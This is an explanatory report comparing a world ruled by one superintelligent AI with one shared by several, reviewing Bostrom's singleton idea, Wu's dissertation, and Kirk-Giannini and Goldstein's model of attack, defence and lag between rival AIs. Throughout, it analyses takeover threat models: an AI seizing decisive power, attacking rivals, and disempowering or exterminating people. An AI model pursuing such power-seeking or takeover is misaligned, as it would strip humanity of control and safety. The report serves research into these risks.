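# One superintelligent AI or several: comparing the best, worst and intermediate outcomes

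## What is being compared

If AI systems come to outperform people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, the future could depend a good deal on how many of them hold power. One system might be able to decide what happens everywhere, or several with different goals might share that power. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked since the late 1990s which outcome is more likely and which would be better for people. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of likelihood the polarity problem, and they tentatively judge that several systems would be safer than one. Wu (2022) makes the bolder claim, in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that several would be better than one in the worst case, in the best case and in between. Wu's dissertation is a short student work, but its case-by-case argument is easy to check.

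### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* reports as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. Bostrom's definition would also include a human with a sufficiently enhanced brain, though the debate over one or several superintelligences is mostly about machines. Including organisations in the comparison makes the definition stricter, since a large firm or a ministry can already do intellectual work that no individual could.

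A superintelligence is aligned when its goals serve human interests in ways people would endorse. A system that ended infectious disease by confining everyone to sterile rooms would not be aligned, because it would serve a real human interest in a way almost nobody would accept. Alignment is separate from ability, so a superintelligence with terrible goals could be as capable as one with good goals.

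Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present a thought experiment in which each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. They treat alignment as a yes-or-no matter, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Wu allows for partial alignment, such as a ruling AI that gives human interests some weight but sometimes ranks them low among its goals.

### One pole or several

In a unipolar world, one superintelligence, or one actor directing it, holds decisive power. This idea relies on what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chooses. An actor could have such a lead and never use it. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, readers argued over whether the United States had such a lead when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. One thought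 it could have taken control of the world by striking Soviet cities early. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle this, because the United States never tried to take control. It would be similarly hard to tell whether an AI had decisive power, because observers would have to infer what it could do from what it had done so far.

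So a unipolar world need not look unipolar. Wu notes that a single ruling AI may have powers it does not use. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it enforces only a few background conditions such as security.

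In a multipolar world, several superintelligences with different goals each hold part of the power and none can control the rest. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines a multipolar scenario as any in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Taken literally, that includes a world of human states with no superintelligence. This broader definition can mislead because it groups human states with superintelligences. People have got by, with some terrible interruptions, among many competing states. That history is evidence about human powers, and applying it to several superintelligences takes further argument.

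A pole must have its own goal and its own power, so a million copies of one system, all working toward one goal, count as one pole. Bostrom (1998) made much the same point in a mailing-list post, where he wrote that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He added in the 2005 note that those minds could pursue different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and still form a singleton.

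| Arrangement | Separate goals? | Separate power? | Poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies of one system, all pursuing one goal | No | No | One |
| Many AIs with their own goals, under an authority that can overrule any of them | Yes | No | One |
| Independent AIs, none able to control the others, that have come to want the same things | No | Yes | One |
| Independent AIs with different goals, none able to control the others | Yes | Yes | Several |

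This report treats independent AIs with converging goals as a single pole. This follows Bostrom, who thought a singleton could form if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. He also described a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. If enough agents adopt such a code and can enforce it, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code may end up coordinating the whole world. A treaty among rival superintelligences could similarly create a singleton if it were enforced strongly enough. If enforcement were weak, they would remain several poles.

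Two copies of a program can run identical code without sharing a goal. If each wants resources for *this copy*, they want incompatible things, and they are two poles if neither can subdue the other. Wu argues that the parts of one AI will never betray the whole, since their interests are identical with its interests. That is plausible for copies whose goal doesn't mention which copy is pursuing it, but the argument fails for selfish copies.

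"Several" also covers a wide range. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an "AI-oligopoly", in which a small number of distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. The diluted world might become an organised market society, or it might fall into a Malthusian trap, where numbers grow until each AI has barely enough to continue. The essay treats the oligopoly and the diluted world as regions of a sliding scale, and an argument can hold in one and fail in the other. For example, three AIs can all watch each other closely and bargain, which a billion cannot do, though a billion may find it harder to conspire against people.

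### Who holds the power

Wu mostly considers AIs that hold power themselves, as do Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. In Wu's single-AI world, the system has the power to settle humanity's fate, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask about systems that act autonomously to gain and keep power. A government, a company or one person might instead direct a superintelligence and, through it, everyone else.

These situations could look much alike from the outside, but human welfare depends on different things in each. If the AI holds power, the outcome depends on whether the AI is aligned. If a dictator directs an obedient AI, it depends on the dictator's aims and on whether the dictator can keep control. The obedient AI isn't aligned in the sense defined above, even though it does exactly what the dictator wants.

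Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it can dominate the world. An argument for a world republic therefore does not by itself support rule by a machine, even though both would be singletons. Bostrom also warned that a single state, elite group or individual might get superintelligence first and use it to harm the rest of humanity or to seize enormous resources.

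The number of poles also depends on which humans direct the AIs. If two hostile governments each run a copy of the same obedient model, there are two poles, because the goals come from the governments. If one government controls five different models from five companies, there is one pole. A single government can also be divided. In the atomic bomb discussion, Grace pointed out that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to do so.

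Wu's dissertation shifts between the two kinds of power. It assumes that super-AIs rule, yet it recommends that each country develop its own AI system as "a good way" to reach multi-AI competition, and it uses the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of a lead too small for dominance. If states held one another in check with AI systems they controlled, the result would be a human-directed multipolar world. It might become an AI-held one if the states lost control, or if they delegated so much that their approval became a formality. Until then, the analogy with rival states fits it far better than it fits a world where the AIs rule.

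### Where the question came from

Bostrom used the word singleton in 1998 but said he was still looking for a really good definition. His 2005 note, which a philosophy journal published the following year, defined a singleton by two abilities. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not require a singleton to be an AI. Bostrom wanted a concept broad enough to cover every arrangement that could solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting for themselves produce a result they would all like to avoid.

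Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could address those problems. It could stop arms races, prevent a scramble to colonise space that burns up resources everyone might have shared, and steer a population away from evolutionary pressures that lead to dreadful outcomes. His case against it is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can copy better-run societies. A bad singleton would have no rivals to check it, and its people would have no other society to join or copy. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he left open whether that would be good.

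*Superintelligence* made AI central to the question. Its fifth chapter discusses whether the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its eleventh covers multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, Grace's summary of the first part of the eleventh chapter, notes that a multipolar scenario could arise naturally or be arranged for the sake of safety. It adds that these scenarios are harder to analyse because a good account of one ruler's goals and abilities can explain much of the outcome, but with several rulers one also needs to know how they will interact.

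Much of that part of the chapter is about economics. In its scenario, cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly under light regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to around the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live, while the owners of capital collect all the income. This is much closer to the fully diluted world than to a standoff between a handful of superintelligences. Grace cautioned against taking the book's short treatment of multipolar outcomes as a sign of consensus, and named the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that such outcomes are more likely.

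### Wu's comparison

Wu complained in 2022 that scholars still paid too little attention to worlds with several powerful AIs. The dissertation compares two situations. In the first, a single super-AI has the power to determine the course of civilisation. The second, "multi-AI competition", requires several AIs with different goals, each holding only partial power over the world. Wu uses "power" mainly to mean the ability to make decisions and carry them out. No AI can destroy or control another, and the situation must be stable for a significant time, though Wu does not claim that it would last for ever.

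Wu argues that such a world is a "non-negligible possibility", then compares the worst, best and intermediate outcomes with one superintelligent AI to the same outcomes with several. In the worst case, humans are enslaved and then neglected or exterminated, and Wu expects rivalry among several AIs to make complete extermination less likely. In the best case, all the AIs are benevolent, and having several means that others can correct one that goes wrong. In the intermediate case, a single AI serves human interests only in part, while a mixed group includes some AIs that people can side with against the hostile ones. Wu concludes that multi-AI competition is preferable "in all possible final scenarios".

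That conclusion is stronger than the claim Wu sets out to defend, which is that multi-AI competition will "probably" be safer, and stronger than the method can support. The method compares worst with worst and best with best, but never the best of one with the worst of the other. A benevolent single ruler would plainly be better for people than a group of AIs that enslaves them, and Wu accepts that humans could be miserable in a world with several AIs. The conclusion therefore has to mean that several AIs are better than one when the two worlds are about equally lucky, and how lucky each is likely to be is a separate question.

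The definition is the bigger problem, because it assumes a stable balance. A balance among several superintelligences might not last, since one could pull ahead and disable the others, perhaps after a war that people do not survive. Wu addresses the chance of a single winner when discussing how likely multi-AI competition is, but the definition excludes that outcome from the comparison of welfare. Wu therefore compares rule by one AI with a multipolar world that has already come through some of its most dangerous moments.

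The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Wu's own arguments. In the best case, fear of punishment or elimination by other AIs deters each system from breaking the rules. In the intermediate case, people and their AI allies can eliminate hostile systems. Both mechanisms require that AIs can be destroyed, but the definition says that no AI can destroy another. The natural fix is to read the definition as saying that no AI can do so alone. A coalition could then destroy an AI, but a coalition strong enough to remove any rule-breaker might also be strong enough to take over, and would at least be closer to becoming a singleton.

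Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't assume that a stable balance will form. In their basic model, the leading AI attacks as soon as it can and its rival survives only by finishing a defence in time, so whether several AIs remain at the end depends on the model's inputs. They also concede that several AIs could survive without being at peace. Long and indecisive conflict could leave humanity as a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs were aligned, and they accept that a single AI could be the safer bet if such conflict is likely enough. Someone deciding today which world to aim for can't choose Wu's stable balance directly. They can support policies that make several AIs more likely, but they must accept the risk that the balance never forms or doesn't hold.

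## Choosing the outcomes and the measure of welfare

Applying Wu's three cases to each of the two worlds gives a grid of six cells. Before filling it in, one has to decide what "worst" and "best" mean, whose welfare counts and how far ahead to look. Each of these choices can reverse the ranking of the two worlds, even though none is a question about AI.

| | Unipolar world | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|
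| Best | The ruling power serves people's interests fully | The powers stay at peace and together serve people's interests fully |
| Intermediate | The ruling power gives people's interests some weight | Some powers help people, while others ignore or oppose them |
| Worst | The ruling power destroys humanity, or leaves people alive with no protection | The powers destroy humanity, on purpose or in a war with one another, or leave people alive with no protection |

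Each cell is scored on a scale where extinction is 0, the best future humanity could reach is 100, and anything worse than extinction is negative. A world that starts with several powers stays in the multipolar column even if a war later leaves only one. Otherwise the column would include only the balances of power that lasted, which was the flaw in Wu's definition.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The grid is a simple case of scenario planning, in which planners describe several plausible futures and ask how well a policy would do in each. Forecasters instead estimate how likely each future is. The UK's Government Office for Science, in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), points out that most forecasting models project past trends and assume that the system keeps working as it does now. Such models become less reliable as the world changes. Scenarios can include a change in the system itself, such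 as the arrival of superintelligence.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, recommends using scenarios for AI partly because AI forecasts have a poor record. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its AI predictions only narrowly beat chance, though a study of a different set of AI questions found the forecasts more accurate. In another tournament, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records debated existential risks for months, but their estimates on AI did not converge.

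Planners combine two or more features of the world into scenarios because the features have to be judged together. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), from the Government Office for Science, combines two axes of uncertainty to give four scenarios. In an example from Convergence Analysis, someone might prefer advanced AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, but might want it sooner if alignment turns out to be easy. Whether several AIs are better than one could likewise depend on how well aligned they are.

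Few strategies work in every scenario, so choosing one still requires judging which scenarios are more likely, and that can't be judged from the number of scenarios on a list. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios with 25 features of the world and cut them to nine yes-or-no ones, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. From the 512 possible combinations, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and chose not to assign likelihoods. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did not think these were unlikely, but misuse mattered more for policy. That is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but the share of bad stories in such a set is not a probability. The six cells above also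 take up equal space but may have very unequal odds.

### Three meanings of "worst"

"Worst" can mean the worst possible outcome, a bad percentile (such as the tenth-worst of a hundred equally likely futures), or the typical member of a class of bad futures. "Best" has the same three meanings. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, so only about one future in ten thousand would be better.

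An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose each world has a hundred equally likely futures. In the unipolar world, one future scores −100 because an AI keeps people alive in misery, 29 end in extinction, and the other 70 score 30. In the multipolar world, one future again scores −100, seven are endless wars and score −20, and the other 92 score 30.

| Meaning of "worst" | Unipolar | Multipolar | Better world |
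|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible future | −100 | −100 | Neither |
| Tenth-worst of a hundred | 0 | 30 | Multipolar |
| Average of all futures at or below zero | −3 | −30 | Unipolar |

The multipolar world has fewer bad futures in this example, but they are worse on average. A percentile reflects how many bad futures there are, while a class average reflects how bad they are.

Wu uses "worst case" in different senses without saying so. In the dissertation, Wu calls the worst cases of the two worlds "basically the same", which may well be true of the most extreme outcomes. Wu then prefers several AIs because they make complete extermination far less likely, which is a claim about probability. Probability does matter, but if a cell's score already includes it, multiplying the score by the cell's probability counts it twice.

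Wu treats the intermediate case differently, as a class of scenarios that differ only in degree. The simplest approach is to treat all three rows as classes and score each cell by the average of its scenarios. That average can be multiplied by the probability of the whole class, whereas the single worst possible future has a probability close to zero. The extremes should still be examined separately, because an average can hide a small chance of something appalling.

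The classes depend on what happens to people, regardless of what the AIs intended, so a war among well-meaning AIs that kills everyone belongs in the bottom row.

### Whose welfare, and which parts of it

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call several AIs safer than one, meaning that people are less likely to be disempowered. Someone could agree and still prefer a single AI if they thought it would give people much better lives if it didn't disempower them. A fuller score has to cover at least five things: whether people survive, how well they live, whether they are free and govern themselves, how widely the benefits are spread, and how much of humanity's long-run potential is realised.

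In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates survival from the quality of what follows. He supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and that the future is then worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. On the 0 to 100 scale, the expected score is 8. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill says the numbers are close to his own views, but the comparison depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. If surviving futures were already worth 90, removing the risk would raise the score more than perfecting them would.

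Survival and quality can also pull against each other. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would also make civilisation 5 percent less valuable for ever, through lost diversity and more authoritarian control. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The change in expected value from an action is

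(*P* with the action − *P* without it) × *K* without it + *P* with the action × (*K* with it − *K* without it).

If civilisation without the government would be worth 100, the first term is a gain of 1 and the second a loss of 5, so the safer world is worse by 4. This example is also invented, but it has the same form as a common argument about singletons, that central control increases safety and reduces freedom. Comparing the two worlds on survival alone misses the second term.

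Freedom can count in its own right or only for its results. Wu takes the first view, writing that "it is better to have a choice than no choice", even if people choose wrongly, because they will at least have fought for their own destiny. To agree, someone who values freedom only for its results would need evidence that people with a choice between AIs end up better off.

Living standards are also hard to score, because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. MacAskill and Moorhouse list three accounts. On hedonism, only good and bad experiences matter. On an objective list view, things such as knowledge and friendship matter too. On the third account, what matters is getting what you want. Today the three mostly give the same results, since health and money tend to help on all of them. The results could differ if an AI were able to redesign people. A hedonist would think it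 very good to have a population of blissful beings with no friendships and no understanding of the world, but someone who holds an objective list view would think it very bad.

How the components combine matters about as much as the components themselves. Suppose a world scores 90 percent on four of the five components and 10 percent on freedom. The average is 74 percent. If the components multiply, so that each one scales the value of the others, the result is under 7 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of the future may well be multiplicative. In their toy model, with five independent factors each drawn evenly between zero and one, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is only about 0.03. One in a thousand futures scores about 0.48 or more. Multiplication seems too harsh for some pairs of components, since good health is worth nearly as much in a somewhat unequal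 world. It is more convincing for survival, because the other components are worth nothing without it.

The scores also depend on whose welfare counts. On the total view in population ethics, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a huge population of modestly happy people can be better than a small population of very happy ones. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, so the small population may be better. Future AIs might have welfare of their own, and they could vastly outnumber people. Forethought counts a future as extinct only if humans have died out with no morally valuable successor, so a world of flourishing AIs and no people need not score 0 on its scale. This report measures only human welfare, so a world without people scores 0 however well the AIs are doing. Anyone who also counts the AIs' welfare would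 have to redo the scores.

### How far ahead to look

The *Futures Toolkit* tells civil servants to look 10 or 20 years ahead, or more, which is short for this question. Suppose a balance among several AIs has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year. Over ten years the chance is under 10 percent, which might seem an acceptable risk for keeping any one AI from ruling. Over a hundred years it is about 63 percent, a figure Convergence Analysis gives for any catastrophe with the same yearly risk. A single ruler could also fail slowly, for example if its goals drifted, so a longer view doesn't automatically favour either world.

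Forethought argues that advanced AI could make arrangements last in a way they never have before, which is a reason to score the far future. Dictatorships have fallen and values have changed, so someone might expect the effects of almost anything done now to fade. But an AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload an earlier version to check that its goals hadn't shifted. If groups later settle different star systems, the distances may make each system so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. Even short-lived power could have lasting effects, because a dictator secure for ten years might use them to gain twenty more, and have advanced AI by the end of those.

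Forethought judges, without a calculation, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The case for a long horizon would hold even if lock-in were less likely than that. If there is a fair chance that the first stable arrangement will last, most of the welfare at stake comes after the transition. The scores therefore apply to whole futures, including the transition and any war in it. MacAskill adds that "long-term" need not mean trillions of years, and someone who considers only the next few centuries still faces most of the same questions.

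### What a score means

A future scores 40 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the best reachable future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. A future scores −100 if a gamble with a 50 percent chance of that future and a 50 percent chance of the best reachable one is exactly as good as extinction. The top of the scale has to be the same future for both worlds, because otherwise a 70 in one column could be worth less than a 60 in the other.

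Moorhouse and MacAskill define value in this way too, with 1 in place of 100. The method works only for people whose rankings of gambles meet four conditions. They must be able to compare any two gambles, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not change which is better, and no outcome can be so good or bad that its probability stops mattering. Some reasonable moral views violate these conditions, for instance by treating some futures as impossible to compare. A gamble's higher score also doesn't imply that anyone should take it, because one can think a gamble better than a sure thing and still think it wrong to take it with other people's lives.

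The scores depend on whether value has an upper limit. If it does, extra good things add less and less as the total nears that limit. On the unbounded view that Moorhouse and MacAskill take most seriously, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. They apply both views to what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live in freedom, peace and great happiness within one solar system. This could be most of the way to the best possible future on a bounded view, but it is close to nothing on the unbounded view, because civilisation might reach 20 billion galaxies.

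Their essay gives illustrative values for three views, shown here multiplied by 100. It also describes a cautious option, with a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of a near-best future and extinction. An ambitious option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of dystopia. The last two rows give the expected scores, with the near-best future counted as 100 and dystopia as the worst reachable future.

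| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reachable future | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.01 | 80 | 80 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst reachable future | −100 | −100 | −1,000,000 |
| Cautious option | 5 | 77 | 77 |
| Ambitious option | 60 | 60 | −99,930 |

Two people could agree on all the facts about AI, including that several AIs would produce something like the cautious option and one AI something like the ambitious option, and still disagree about which world is better.

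The bounded views fit common sense better. Few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a one-in-a-thousand chance of something grander and extinction otherwise. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views hard to make work. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain many other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that the curve is almost straight, and the view works like an unbounded one. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how bad things are counted. If good and bad totals level off separately, a civilisation spread across the stars could lose most of its score because of one solar system's worth of suffering. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the ceiling is applied, adding one happy solar system could take a universe split evenly between joy and misery from worthless to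 excellent.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to defend than a limit on how good it can be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, however bad it was to begin with. But if value has a low upper limit and no lower limit, a tiny chance of a vast hell can outweigh every good future, and extinction starts to look attractive. Forethought treats this as a reason to doubt such views.

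For a comparison of human welfare, an upper limit on scores is still the more natural starting point, because what the unbounded view adds depends mostly on how many galaxies people fill. Negative scores have no fixed limit. On the unbounded view, a tiny score can still describe a wonderful place. A comment on the essays' framing in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of such futures as barren or neutral. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score very little.

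### Whether the middle row matters

One argument for ignoring the intermediate row is Bostrom's suggestion that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Forethought calls this claim Dichotomy and examines three ways to support it. If it is true, almost all that matters is the chance of a very good future, and the grid reduces to a comparison of survival odds.

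One argument that few futures have intermediate value is that any decent civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best. But a dictator who cannot be removed might not care what is good, or might avoid learning it. Another argument is that value has a low ceiling, so most surviving futures come near it. Bad futures would still be spread out below zero, and making one less terrible could matter a great deal. The last argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a future without it is nearly worthless. Forethought is agnostic about that premise but denies that it would rule out intermediate outcomes, because different groups might control different shares of the resources. If a group that uses them perfectly holds 30 percent and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future scores about 30.

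This objection applies most directly to a multipolar world, where several powers with different goals would each hold a share of the resources. A single ruler could also divide its resources between people and its other aims, but nothing would force it to. Several powers might each achieve more than their own share would allow if they traded with one another. Forethought adds that someone who is unsure whether outcomes fall into two sharp clusters or spread smoothly should usually give substantial probability to intermediate outcomes, unless the best futures would be far better if the clusters were real.

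The *Futures Toolkit* reaches a similar view from ordinary policy work, where most potential futures mix appealing and disturbing features. Policy experience is weak evidence about superintelligence, but the arguments that intermediate outcomes are very unlikely aren't strong enough to outweigh it. The middle row may hold a large share of the likely futures, ranging from an AI that keeps people much as we keep giant pandas to one that gives them nearly everything they could want.

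## How each world arises and whether it lasts

A single superintelligence could gain decisive power by getting so far ahead that nobody can stop it, or by starting among rivals and later defeating or merging with them. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* concerns the first route, and Wu responds to it at length in a dissertation.

### The first-mover argument

Bostrom argues that the first project to build a superintelligence may well gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that an AI with such an advantage would probably use it. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. It spends the first nine months reaching what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. If the leading project starts six months before the next one, it has a strong superintelligence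 three months before its rival reaches the crossover, so a six-month lead produces an enormous difference in ability.

An AI project might also grow more efficiently than a human one. In a large organisation, people pursue their own interests at its expense, colleagues cover for them, and messages travel slowly through the layers of management. The parts of an AI could share one goal and communicate almost instantly, and they would have no reason to sell the project's secrets. Even if a rival learned how the leader's system worked, it would need time to rebuild its equipment and software around the new method.

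Human groups that could take over the world might not try, because they may want only so much power, settle for good enough outcomes, misjudge their chances or fail to agree among themselves. An AI built to maximise some goal might not be held back in these ways, and power helps with almost any goal. Wu finds this plausible but not certain, because an AI with several objectives might choose a plan that serves all of them without ruling anyone. This reply is weak because power would help an AI with several objectives about as much as an AI with one.

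Wu's stronger argument is that the lead would not be large enough. If reaching superintelligence takes years, competitors have time to make their own discoveries. The leader may also hit a bottleneck while the others catch up. Research teams draw on much the same published science, and human organisations leak, so a breakthrough in one place is likely to appear elsewhere soon. The leader also can't disable projects it doesn't know about, and some competitors may be working in secret.

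It also takes time to turn a discovery into power. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945. In the meantime, a competitor only needs to become able to resist the leader, which doesn't require matching everything the leader could do with the breakthrough. Wu expects this to take less time than the leader would need to dominate.

Physical limits might also slow the leader. Wu calculates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, drew more than 164,000 watts, against about 20 for a human player. But shortages of power and hardware would slow the followers too, and the leader may have more of both. The argument also fits badly with Wu's claim that one person or a small team might be able to build a self-improving AI, so that many would spring up independently. If superintelligence needs enough hardware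 to hold the leader back, few projects can afford to build it.

These replies are enough for Wu's stated purpose, which is only to show that several AIs are a real possibility, but they don't show how likely that outcome is. The claim that resisting is quicker than dominating comes closest to doing so, because it compares two lengths of time, but it leaves out how late the competitor starts.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

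Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model that includes the late start, in a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and circulated for comment. The model begins with two AIs, a leader and a laggard. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when the system is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. In the model, an attack permanently disempowers any rival that hasn't finished a defence, and a finished defence always works.

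The model has four quantities, all measured in time. *T* is the length of a takeoff, *A* is the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack, *D* is the time needed to prepare a defence, and *L* is the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, its earliest attack comes at *T* + *A*. The laggard's earliest defence comes at *L* + *T* + *D*. The result is one pole if

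*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

In Bostrom's example, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect who wins, which is surprising given how much his argument relies on a fast one. The trailing project is six months behind at every stage, so if an attack takes five months, the leader wins whether the takeoff lasts one year or ten.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions, though. The first is that both takeoffs take equally long. They might not if making a system safe also slows it down, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. A laggard that spends two extra months on safety during its takeoff is in effect two months further behind. The second is that only the timing of the defence matters, however much stronger the attacker has become. If a much more capable attacker could break through a finished defence, the widening gap in Bostrom's example would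 matter again. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open which treatment is better.

The inequality also accounts for how far behind the laggard is, which Wu's claim about resistance omits. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes three, resisting is ten times quicker than dominating, but a laggard that is 28 days behind still loses because it finishes its defence on day 31.

Nobody knows the real values, so the authors offer two ways to work with guesses. The first uses only the order of the three lengths of time. In their example, someone expects the lag to be a matter of months, and attack and defence to be a matter of days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

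| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One pole |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One pole |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One pole |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One pole |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Either |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Either |

If the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack, the two together do as well. The first four rows therefore all give one pole, and their probabilities add up to 0.92. In the last two rows, the order alone doesn't determine the result. For example, with a ten-day attack and a six-day lag, a three-day defence is ready in time, but a five-day defence is a day late. This person's probability of one pole is therefore between 0.92 and 1.

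The second method gives each quantity a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. In one example the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, in any unit of time, such as days. Their standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1. One pole results if lag plus defence minus attack is above zero. This averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three quantities are independent, their variances sum to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the standard deviation is about 4.4. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the chance of one pole is about 0.003. In the paper's other example, the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and one pole is almost certain.

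The answer of 0.003 depends heavily on the small standard deviations assumed for the lag and the attack. If both were 10 days instead of 3, with the same averages, the chance of one pole would be about 0.20. Real uncertainty about an attack by a superintelligence is surely wider than three days either way. The model is more useful for showing which beliefs lead to which conclusion than for forecasting.

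Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence and lag are both likely to take longer than attack. For defence, they draw on cybersecurity research. If a system has a hundred hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is 1 in 100. The defender gains the advantage if it can find and fix nearly all the flaws. Two superintelligences might search thoroughly enough to do this, but the laggard would have to finish before the first attack.

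The lag between projects depends partly on how many there are, because projects are closer together in ability when there are more of them. It also depends on whether ability grows smoothly. If ability grows in unpredictable jumps, the first project to make a jump could be alone at the new level for a long time.

### When attacking is a choice

In the basic model the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI choose the action with the highest expected utility. If *p* is the leader's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when

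*p* × (utility of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of failing) > utility of not attacking.

With invented utilities of 100 for a successful attack, 60 for not attacking and 50 for a failed attack, the leader attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 20 percent. If a failed attack would bring retaliation, lowering its utility to −200, the leader attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 87 percent.

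According to the paper, winning should have far higher utility for the leader than failing or not attacking, because a defeated rival can't interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it later. Failing is probably a little worse than not attacking, since it wastes resources and may end the leader's trade with the rival. The paper concludes that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. The laggard will almost always defend, since even a small chance of success is better than certain defeat. Raising the penalty for a failed attack therefore makes several poles more likely. So does building AIs whose goals can be almost fully satisfied without world domination, because they have less to gain from winning.

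The laggard could also attack first, but it would have to make up the lag, so its attack would succeed only if *A* + *L* < *D*. If it spent its time preparing an attack, it would also have no defence if the leader struck sooner, so it will usually do better to defend.

An AI may not know whether it leads. Suppose one AI is six months ahead of another, an attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes two. Counting from when the leader starts, its attack would be ready in month four and would succeed, because the laggard's defence would not be ready until month eight. The laggard's attack would be ready in month ten and would fail, because the leader's defence could be ready by month two. An AI that thinks it equally likely to be either has at best a 50 percent chance of success if it attacks, and it may be attacked while it prepares. This uncertainty makes defence more attractive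 and a world with several superintelligent AIs more likely.

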